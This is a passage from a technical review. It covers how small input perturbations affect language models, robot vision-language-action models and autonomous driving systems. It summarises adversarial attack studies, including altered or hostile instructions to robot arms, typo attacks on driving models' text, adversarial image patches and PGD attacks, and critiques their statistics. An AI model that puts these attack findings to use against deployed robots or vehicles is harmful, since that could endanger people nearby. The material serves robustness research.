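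The experiment is a hard test for embedding distance because it drew each replacement token from the original token's nearest neighbours, which kept the distances within a message similar. Embedding distance might do better at separating a one-word edit from a complete rewrite. The experiment is most informative about edits of nearly equal size, such as the typo and the flip, and its results give little reason to rely on embedding distance for those.

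The model-based distance predicts far better, but it is of little use as a forecast. Calculating it along the line between two prompts requires running the model on both prompts and at points between them, which takes more computation than comparing the two outputs. A version that uses only the original prompt needs less computation. On the pairs of a message and its variant, it had a correlation of 0.35 on GPT-2-small but only 0.22 on Qwen3-0.6B, hardly better than Euclidean distance.

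*Small Edits, Big Consequences* also finds no consistent advantage for embedding distance. Measures of lost text were the strongest predictors under deletion. After flips, the outcome was linked to both the loss of content words and the embedding distance between prompts. Overall, embedding distance can distinguish some edits with the same edit distance, but the evidence does not show that it predicts their effects well.

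### How a prompt change spreads through the layers

An edit that is small in the prompt can become large inside the model. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, compared prompts with the same meaning at each layer of several models. Let Δh be the difference between two such prompts' hidden states, the lists of numbers that a layer computes, and let g be the gradient of the correct token's log-probability with respect to the hidden state. To first order, the log-probability changes by at most ‖g‖ · ‖Δh‖.

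In Llama 3.2 3B, ‖Δh‖ grew from nearly 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The gradient shrank across the layers, but not enough to keep the bound small. In one comparison on Qwen1.5-4B, typos moved the hidden states most, followed by formatting errors and then paraphrases. This broadly matches *Brittlebench*, where most models were more robust to paraphrases than to word-level edits.

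A large bound allows a large effect but doesn't guarantee one, because Δh may be nearly at right angles to g, as random noise is for images. However, Liu and Chu found that models with smaller average bounds tended to be less sensitive than others in the same family. When they forced Δh to zero at a chosen layer, the model became less sensitive to wording. This shows that Δh matters, but not whether its size or its direction is responsible, because setting Δh to zero removes both.

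Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, followed six kinds of corruption through small GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 models, using 300 text passages. They measured the normalised edit distance between the outputs for clean and corrupted passages, and the loss, which is higher when the model gives less probability to the text. The table shows results for the smallest GPT-2 model, whose loss on clean text was 3.9:

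| Corruption | Output change, 30% | Output change, 50% | Loss, 30% | Loss, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 0.88 | 0.93 | 7.2 | 6.7 |
| Keyboard typos | 0.80 | 0.85 | 7.2 | 7.0 |
| Random tokens | 0.58 | 0.67 | 8.6 | 10.2 |
| Random words | 0.57 | 0.66 | 7.4 | 8.6 |
| Synonyms | 0.42 | 0.54 | 5.4 | 6.1 |
| Shuffled tokens | 0.39 | 0.51 | 6.0 | 6.9 |

Equal percentages are not equal edit sizes, because some count characters and others count words. Replacing 30% of the characters alters about 83% of five-letter words, while replacing 30% of the words leaves the other 70% intact. Even within the random-character row, going from 30% to 50% changed the output more but lowered the loss. The rule that a larger budget cannot weaken an attack does not apply here, because nobody optimised these corruptions.

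A larger change in a model's activations also doesn't always mean a larger change in its output. Chan and colleagues estimated how many independent directions a layer's activations vary in. Random tokens increased this number most, but random characters changed the generated text more, even though they lowered the number in the early layers. Replacing tokens changed the number more in the GPT-2 models than in the Qwen2.5 models, but raised the loss of the GPT-2 models less. The two families' losses are hard to compare because their tokenisers differ, so this doesn't establish which family is more robust.

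A further test held edit distance fixed. Chan and colleagues replaced tokens at randomly chosen positions, selecting the new tokens either at random or with HotFlip, an attack that uses gradients to choose harmful replacements. With up to 5% of the tokens replaced, GPT-2's loss rose from 3.9 to 4.8 with random replacements and to 5.4 with HotFlip. With up to 30% replaced, it rose to 8.5 and 11.0, respectively. All six models showed the same pattern.

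The gap between random and chosen changes is much smaller than it usually is for images, probably because a token cannot change only slightly, so even a random replacement puts a wrong word into the text. The attack also controlled only the replacement tokens, not their positions, so it probably fell short of the worst possible edit.

### The direction of an internal change

The size of the change that a rewritten prompt causes inside a model partly predicts failure. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied rewritten multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly in their original form. For Qwen3-32B, the study compared pairs of rewrites of the same question, one that caused an error and one that did not. In 68% of the pairs, the model's internal state at a late layer differed more from its state on the original question for the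 rewrite that caused the error. In 78% of the pairs, this difference also grew more over the next two layers for that rewrite.

To test whether the direction of a change matters as well as its size, the researchers tried to repair errors by altering the model's internal computation. They used 250 new questions from ReClor, a reading and logic benchmark, and had an AI model write and screen the rewrites. Rewriting questions that Qwen3-32B had answered correctly caused 27 clear errors. For each error, the researchers took one attention component, which gathers information from other parts of the prompt, and calculated the difference between its outputs on the original and rewritten questions. They added this difference to the component's output during the rewritten run and let the remaining layers run.

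This repaired 13 of the 27 errors. Random changes of the same length, four for each error, repaired none in 108 attempts.

Random directions are a weak comparison here, for the same reason that random noise rarely fools an image model. A second experiment therefore added a stricter control, which took the direction from a different question with the same correct answer letter. It also tested each question with the answers in four different orders. These were the results for the 37 errors:

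| Direction of the added change | Errors repaired |
|---|---|
| From the same question | 16 of 37 |
| Random | 0 of 148 |
| From another question, same answer letter | 10 of 148 |
| From another question, different answer letter | 4 of 148 |

The direction from the same question succeeded 43% of the time, and the direction from another question with the same letter succeeded 7% of the time. Pushing the model towards the right letter therefore explains only a small part of the effect. The added changes were almost exactly the same length, so their size cannot explain the difference either.

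The repair works only on some errors. It can't serve as a defence against unknown rewrites because calculating it requires the original question. In an earlier test, applying repairs of this kind to all rewrites, whether or not they had caused an error, had no clear average benefit. Some rewrites had made the model favour the correct answer more strongly, and the repair undid that improvement.

The order of the answers also affected whether a rewrite caused an error. Hu and colleagues found 32 rewrites that caused an error in at least one of the four orders. Of these, 28 caused an error in only one order, and none in all four. The edit to the question was the same in every order, so neither its edit distance nor its meaning can explain why the model failed in some orders and not others.

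## From a wrong output to a failed task in robots and vehicles

A language model's error on a prompt produces one wrong answer, but a robot or car acts on its model's output, takes a new camera image and acts again, often many times a second. This feedback loop can correct an error or make it worse.

### How a loop absorbs an error or lets it grow

A hypothetical car 1.8 metres wide is in the middle of a lane 3.5 metres wide, with 0.85 metres to spare on each side. A perturbed camera image makes it drift 0.2 metres to the right within a second. If the steering system can measure the car's offset from the centre, it removes half of that offset every second. The table gives the offset in metres for one perturbed second and for a perturbation that continues. In the last column, the perturbation also shifts the lane lines the model detects, so the steering system measures no offset to correct.

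| Second | One error, corrected | Repeated error, corrected | Repeated error, not corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.39 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 2.00 |

A steering error adds 0.2 metres to the car's offset each second. If the system corrects a share c of the offset each second, the offset settles at 0.2/c, which is 0.4 metres here because c = 0.5. With c = 0, the same error makes the offset keep growing, and the car crosses the line in the fifth second.

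Robot arms may recover less easily than this car. Trinh, Akhtar and Azam (2026) report in *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* that starting a simulated arm in an unusual position cut two models' success rates by 57.5 and 67.1 percentage points. An early error that moves the arm to an unfamiliar position could therefore make the task fail even if every later image is unperturbed.

### A robot arm with altered instructions

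In *When Alignment Fails*, Yan, Xie and colleagues (2025) present VLA-Fool, a set of attacks that change a vision-language-action model's instruction or camera image. They test the attacks on OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned for the simulated benchmark LIBERO. LIBERO's tasks, such as putting a carton of orange juice in a basket, fall into four suites that emphasise spatial relations, objects, goals and long sequences of steps.

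Four of the attacks each alter one semantic feature of the instruction:

- Reference: "the black bowl" becomes "the one".
- Attribute: "red" becomes "blue", or "large" becomes "small".
- Negation or comparison: "smallest" becomes "second smallest".
- Quantifier or scope: "all" becomes "some", or "between" becomes "near".

VLA-Fool gives no failure rates for unaltered tasks. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2025) measured these rates in *ADVLA* for OpenVLA on the same four suites, with 500 attempts per suite. The last column below subtracts the average of their rates from each of VLA-Fool's averages.

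| Change | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Mean | Above clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (*ADVLA*) | 15.3% | 11.6% | 20.8% | 46.3% | 23.5% | |
| Reference | 50.0% | 83.3% | 88.1% | 75.0% | 74.1% | 50.6 |
| Attribute | 33.3% | 83.3% | 54.8% | 54.2% | 56.4% | 32.9 |
| Negation | 36.7% | 46.7% | 45.2% | 75.0% | 52.3% | 28.8 |
| Quantifier | 40.5% | 43.3% | 36.7% | 50.0% | 39.9% | 16.4 |
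| Patch on an object | 64.0% | 66.8% | 77.8% | 94.6% | 75.4% | 51.9 |
| Patch on the robot arm | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 76.5 |
| Gaussian noise | 21.4% | 86.7% | 19.1% | 66.7% | 48.5% | 25.0 |

The order of the attacks stays the same after the subtraction, but the effects are much smaller. The quantifier edits, for example, added only about 16 points to the failure rate. On the long tasks they added less than 4, because OpenVLA fails almost half of those even without the edits.

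The subtraction is approximate because the two studies may have used different model versions and time limits. One kind of noise in VLA-Fool produced a 33.3% failure rate on the long tasks, well below the clean rate of 46.3%. Noise is unlikely to have helped the robot, so either the baselines differ or the result is due to chance.

Yan and colleagues ran only five trials per task, so some of the differences they report could be due to chance. A suite of ten tasks would have 50 attempts, making every rate a multiple of 2%, but most of the published rates instead fit totals of 42, 30, 42 and 24 attempts. Each four-suite mean therefore has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. The gap between reference and quantifier edits is far too large to be due to chance, but the gap between attribute and negation edits could be.

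The paper's text and table also disagree in several places:

- The introduction puts failure rates above 60% in every category, but nine of the table's 20 averages are lower.
- The text gives 83.3% for speckle noise, and the table gives 53.8%.
- The text calls quantifier edits the least effective in all settings, but on the spatial tasks they caused more failures than attribute or negation edits.
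- The printed means for negation and quantifier edits do not match their own rows, which average 50.9% and 42.6%.

As with the flipped coding problems, a failure in this test is not always a mistake, because a robot whose instruction is changed from the red block to the blue one should pick up the blue one. Some of the failures Yan and colleagues describe are more clearly mistakes. When a negated phrase described the middle drawer, the robot found no drawer and moved at random. When an edit made the position of a bowl on a stove less clear, the arm reached the stove but closed its gripper on air.

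### Does similarity of meaning predict failure?

On the spatial suite, Yan and colleagues found more failures when the altered instructions were less similar in meaning to the originals, as measured by a sentence encoder. A meaning-based measure of size therefore predicted the effect there, unlike the embedding distances that ranked one-token edits poorly in the chatbot experiment. The edits in VLA-Fool range from a single word to whole added sentences, so they vary more in size than one-token edits.

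The result covers only one suite. Yan and colleagues chose it because they considered the other tasks harder, but the clean rates from *ADVLA* show that OpenVLA fails even less often on the object suite. Repeating the comparison there would be a good test. Still, the length of an edit was a poor guide to its effect. Putting a hostile sentence in front of the instruction produced a 23.8% failure rate on the spatial tasks, only about 9 percentage points above the clean rate and lower than the rate for any of the four kinds of word change.

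### Patches, noise and the budget

VLA-Fool's patches did more harm than its noise, but the study did not match the two in any norm, so the comparison doesn't show whether size, location or direction caused the difference. The patch on the robot arm may have worked best because the model relies heavily on visual information about the arm. In *ADVLA*, the visual encoder's attention maps were concentrated mainly on the arm.

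The average for Gaussian noise also combines very different results. Noise barely changed failure rates on the spatial and goal tasks, but raised them from about 12% to 87% on the object tasks.

Zhang and colleagues varied the budget itself. Their attack perturbs every camera image so that the features OpenVLA extracts from it change as much as possible, without aiming at any particular movement. The table gives mean failure rates over the four suites:

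| ℓ∞ budget | Steps in the attack | Failures, attack | Failures, random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| 2/255 | 2 | 39.2% | 24.3% |
| 4/255 | 4 | 90.7% | 25.2% |
| 8/255 | 8 | 100% | 23.9% |

Failures rise steadily with the budget under attack and hardly change under random noise. But the number of attack steps rises with the budget too, so the table does not isolate the effect of size. With the budget fixed at 4/255, going from four steps to six raised the failure rate from 90.7% to 100%. Running eight steps at 2/255 would show how much of the first row's lower failure rate is due to using fewer steps.

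A perturbation's direction matters as much for a robot's task as for a label. If VLA-Fool's Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 30 brightness levels in the image the model receives, its ℓ2 length is about 46. A perturbation within 8/255 made every attempt fail, although its ℓ2 length is at most 12.

Long tasks give an error more chances to matter. At 2/255, the attack made the robot fail about a quarter of the long tasks it would otherwise have completed, compared with about a fifth in the other suites. The difference is in the direction we would expect if errors accumulate, but it is small.

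### Errors at different stages of the pipeline

Trinh and colleagues compared three robot models on LIBERO. OpenVLA-OFT turns images directly into movements. DeepThinkVLA first writes a plan in words, and RD-VLA refines an internal state by running the same layers 12 times. The table gives the share of tasks completed, from 600 attempts per entry, when the perturbation enters through the camera image:

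| Perturbation | OpenVLA-OFT | DeepThinkVLA | RD-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5% | 93.0% | 89.2% |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.2 | 89.0% | 92.7% | 14.8% |
| FGSM, 8/255 | 83.5% | 55.8% | 65.2% |
| PGD, 8/255 | 18.2% | 49.8% | 0.0% |

On a 224-by-224 image, the noise is more than six times as long as the PGD perturbation, yet it lowered OpenVLA-OFT's score by only about 8 points, while PGD lowered it by 78. RD-VLA is the exception, since plain noise made it fail most of its tasks. RD-VLA's FGSM figure is not comparable with the others, because the perturbations used on it came from DeepThinkVLA's gradients.

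RD-VLA's weakness does not come from error building up with each pass through its repeated layers. Going from 8 to 12 passes increased the change in the robot's movement per unit of perturbation by only 0.5%, whereas the researchers estimated that it would double if each pass magnified the error. They suspect the image encoder and the state on which the passes converge. The study has only one model of each type, and the three also differ in size and training, so it can't show that reasoning through repeated passes is fragile in general.

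Errors in the written plan had little effect on task success. When Trinh and colleagues replaced the object named in DeepThinkVLA's plan with a random one, the success rate fell by about 8 percentage points. The robot usually still completed the original task, presumably because the later layers still received the image and the instruction. Switching off the written reasoning also made no detectable difference under image noise.

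Noise added to the movement commands had a much sharper effect. All three models completed at least 76% of tasks when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, but at most 9% when it was 0.5. The loop may be able to correct small random errors in movement but not larger ones in time.

This threshold helps explain why PGD is so damaging to RD-VLA. At 8/255, PGD shifted the model's movement commands by an average length of about 1.5. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 has a typical length of about 1.2 over the six values it affects. If both measurements use the same units, PGD's shift is past the point where nearly every task fails.

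### The stop sign that was missed 71% of the time

In driving research, one result has become a standard warning against judging attacks by a model's errors alone. Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, cite it as showing that attacks with over 70% misdetection can leave the whole driving system unaffected. It comes from Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*

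The researchers printed stop signs carrying perturbations from earlier studies, placed them beside a real road and filmed them at distances from 45 metres down to 4. They measured how often four object detectors, now several years old, recognised the signs at each distance. A simulated car then drove towards a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 miles per hour, and the simulation dropped detections to match the measured rates. The most effective attack made the detector YOLO v2 miss the sign 71.2% of the time. In ten runs per condition, the car never crossed the stop line under any of the five attacks.

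The measurements at each distance put the 71.2% in a different light:

| Distance | Clean sign missed | Altered sign missed |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 0% | 41.8% |
| 5–10 m | 0% | 10.0% |
| 10–15 m | 28.7% | 23.8% |
| 15–20 m | 68.7% | 65.4% |
| 20–25 m | 100% | 99.9% |
| 25–45 m | 100% | 100% |
| Mean of the nine ranges | 66.4% | 71.2% |

YOLO v2 could not recognise even a clean sign beyond 20 metres, so its miss rate by the same measure would have been 66.4% without an attack. The perturbation added less than 5 percentage points, all within 10 metres. A car that needs about 15 metres to stop from 30 miles per hour needs about 10 from 25, so the extra misses came too late to affect whether it stopped in time.

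Results on another detector, YOLO v5, are better evidence that a driving system can tolerate errors. An attack raised the miss rate from 26.0% to 41.0%, but the car still stopped every time. It did so because the tracker keeps a detected object until the detector has missed it several times in a row, six in one common setting. If the detector misses the object in 10% of frames independently, the probability that it misses six given frames in a row is about one in a million. At a miss rate of 98%, the probability is 89%.

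### Driving systems that did fail

Many newer driving systems have no separate tracker. *AD²* (2026), by Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, tested two such systems, Transfuser and Interfuser, which turn sensor data directly into a planned path. Both also use lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, but the attacks did not alter the lidar data. The tests used a simulated 1.1-kilometre route with dense traffic.

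The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each violation. Hitting another vehicle multiplies the score by 0.6 and running a red light by 0.7. One of the attacks adds false objects to the camera images within an ℓ∞ limit of 4 or 8, presumably in units of 1/255. The cameras supply 20 images a second, and the attack alters all of them, every fourth or every eleventh:

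| Limit | Images attacked | Transfuser, score | Interfuser, score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 100 | 74.2 |
| 4 | all | 23.4 | 70.0 |
| 4 | every 4th | 1.1 | 70.0 |
| 4 | every 11th | 60.0 | 42.0 |
| 8 | all | 5.4 | 50.0 |
| 8 | every 4th | 21.6 | 35.0 |
| 8 | every 11th | 60.0 | 42.0 |

In the six comparisons by Sahu and colleagues, doubling the limit on this attack lowered the score in three, made no difference in two and raised it in one. They conclude that the attack becomes more effective as the limit grows, but the worst score came from the smaller limit with only a quarter of the images attacked.

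Such irregularities are not surprising. Each score equals one product of penalties, so it appears to come from a single run. One extra collision cuts the score by 40%. The simulator is also partly random, and a slight change in steering alters how the surrounding traffic behaves. Timing could matter too, because a false object may do more harm at a junction than on an empty stretch of road.

The table supports the claim that the attack causes violations better than it supports any ranking of the budgets or intervals. All 12 attacked runs had at least one violation, and neither clean run had any. With a different attack, which simulates electromagnetic interference with the camera, 7 of 18 runs had no violations. Interfuser scored 100 in three of them, compared with 74.2 without an attack, when it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time.

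Nguyen and colleagues tested small physical cars at 1 to 2 metres per second, but measured steering deviation rather than crashes. PGD changed the steering by an average of 0.42 on the car's control scale. Computing the attack on board also cut the frame rate by 68.5%, but this slowdown seems unlikely to be the main cause of the steering change, because attacks that only slowed the system cut the frame rate by about 75% and changed the steering by less than 0.1.

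### Typing errors in a car's instructions

Some driving models also receive written instructions and explain their decisions in words. In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) corrupted the text given to two such models, NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1 and 1.5, with wrong capitals, scrambled words and stray characters. They left the camera images unchanged. In 50 simulated drives, random corruption at every step pushed the car significantly further from the reference path in 72% of drives with Alpamayo 1 and 48% with Alpamayo 1.5.

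In tests on single predictions, with no feedback, the attack could try many corruptions and keep the most effective one, but it changed the predicted path enough to count as a success only 33.6% and 11.5% of the time. Small deviations adding up during a drive would explain why random typing errors had more effect with feedback than chosen ones had without it. However, the two tests define success differently, so the figures don't measure this accumulation directly.

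Teymoorianfard and colleagues subtract the deviation of a clean drive from that of the attacked drive, which removes the model's usual drift. The attack counts as a success if the remaining deviation stays above a threshold for long enough. But two clean drives can also diverge by chance, and comparing them would show how often the test counts a success when there is no attack.

On single predictions, the attack changed the meaning of Alpamayo 1's stated reasoning in 76% to 89% of cases, depending on the part of the reasoning it targeted, but these changes correlated only weakly with changes in the path. For three of those targets, the collision rate was 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points lower after a successful attack than before. Alpamayo 1.5 was harder to disrupt, but its collision rate rose after several kinds of successful attack on its reasoning.

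Heavier corruption increased the success rates, so size helped predict the effect within this one kind of edit. Meaning mattered less than in VLA-Fool, since correctly spelled malicious instructions had little effect on either model.

### A stalled car and a car off the road

A single score can obscure large differences in how a model fails. When *AD²* blurred every image, Transfuser completed 65% of the route with 11 collisions and three red-light violations, and scored 0.13. Under the strongest electromagnetic interference, it scored 0.26 with no penalised violations, but it left its lane and got stuck after only about 3 metres.

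*Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), by Zeng, He and colleagues, proposes closed-loop measures that distinguish stalling from leaving the road, straying from the route or hitting something. The paper treats stalling as a low-severity disruption and leaving the road or the route as a high-severity one.

Ranking failures by severity is more informative than reporting a success rate, although the right ranking depends on where the failure happens. Stopping is a nuisance in a car park but may cause a serious crash in the fast lane of a motorway. The categories can also overlap, as in the run where Transfuser left its lane before it got stuck.

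Zeng and colleagues also compared attacks on single predictions, counting an attack as successful if the planned path led to a collision, left the road or strayed too far from the lane. On daytime images, their attack succeeded 87.1% of the time against SimLingo, a vision-language-action model for driving. Another attack, PerC-AL, succeeded 71.4% of the time, although it changed the images more, as measured by the perceptual distance LPIPS. Against Transfuser in ordinary traffic, PerC-AL succeeded more often than the new attack (97.1% versus 88.2%), but it badly distorted the images. The amount of visible change did not predict the success rate across attacks and models. Neither quantity measures how the car would respond once it could correct its path.

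### When a model's error forecasts a failed task

A model's error predicts task failure well if it lasts through the period when the system has to act, reaches an output that controls movement, and is too large for the rest of the system to correct. The average error over all images does not show whether an error meets these conditions.

Wang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. After finding no violations, they redesigned the attacks to concentrate on the critical range, between the distance at which a detector first recognises a clean sign and the distance the car needs to stop:

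| Detector, speed and attack | Missed overall | Missed in the critical range | Runs past the stop line |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2, 25 mph, original | 71.2% | 33.1% | 0% |
| YOLO v2, 25 mph, partly redesigned | 74.2% | 54.7% | 90% |
| YOLO v2, 25 mph, fully redesigned | 87.8% | 84.6% | 100% |
| YOLO v5, 35 mph, original | 41.0% | 26.6% | 0% |
| YOLO v5, 35 mph, fully redesigned | 62.3% | 57.4% | 100% |

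When the overall miss rate for YOLO v2 rose by only 3 points, the share of runs with a violation rose from zero to nine in ten. Every run with YOLO v5 had a violation at an overall miss rate of 62.3%, while no run with YOLO v2 had one at 71.2%.

Even the rate in the critical range does not fully predict task failure, because the critical range depends on the car's speed. The fully redesigned sign for YOLO v5 produced a violation rate of 0% at 25 miles per hour, 80% at 30 and 100% at 35. The detector recognised the sign in nearly every frame between 10 and 15 metres, early enough for the car to stop at 25 miles per hour but too late at 35.

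The tracker and brakes also affect whether the car stops in time. With the original YOLO v5 attack at 35 miles per hour, gentle braking and a tracker that deletes objects after five missed frames, the car ran past the line in 50% of runs. Harder braking reduced this to zero with the same sign and detection rates. The earlier result of no violations therefore held for particular settings. Even for those settings, ten runs per condition could not rule out a true violation rate of up to about 26%.

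It also did not extend to pedestrians. Before the researchers redesigned it, an existing attack that prints a pattern on a person's T-shirt led to collisions in 47% of runs on average. With YOLO v5, the collision rate rose from 0% at 25 miles per hour to 10% at 30 and 60% at 35, although the shirt and its pattern stayed the same.
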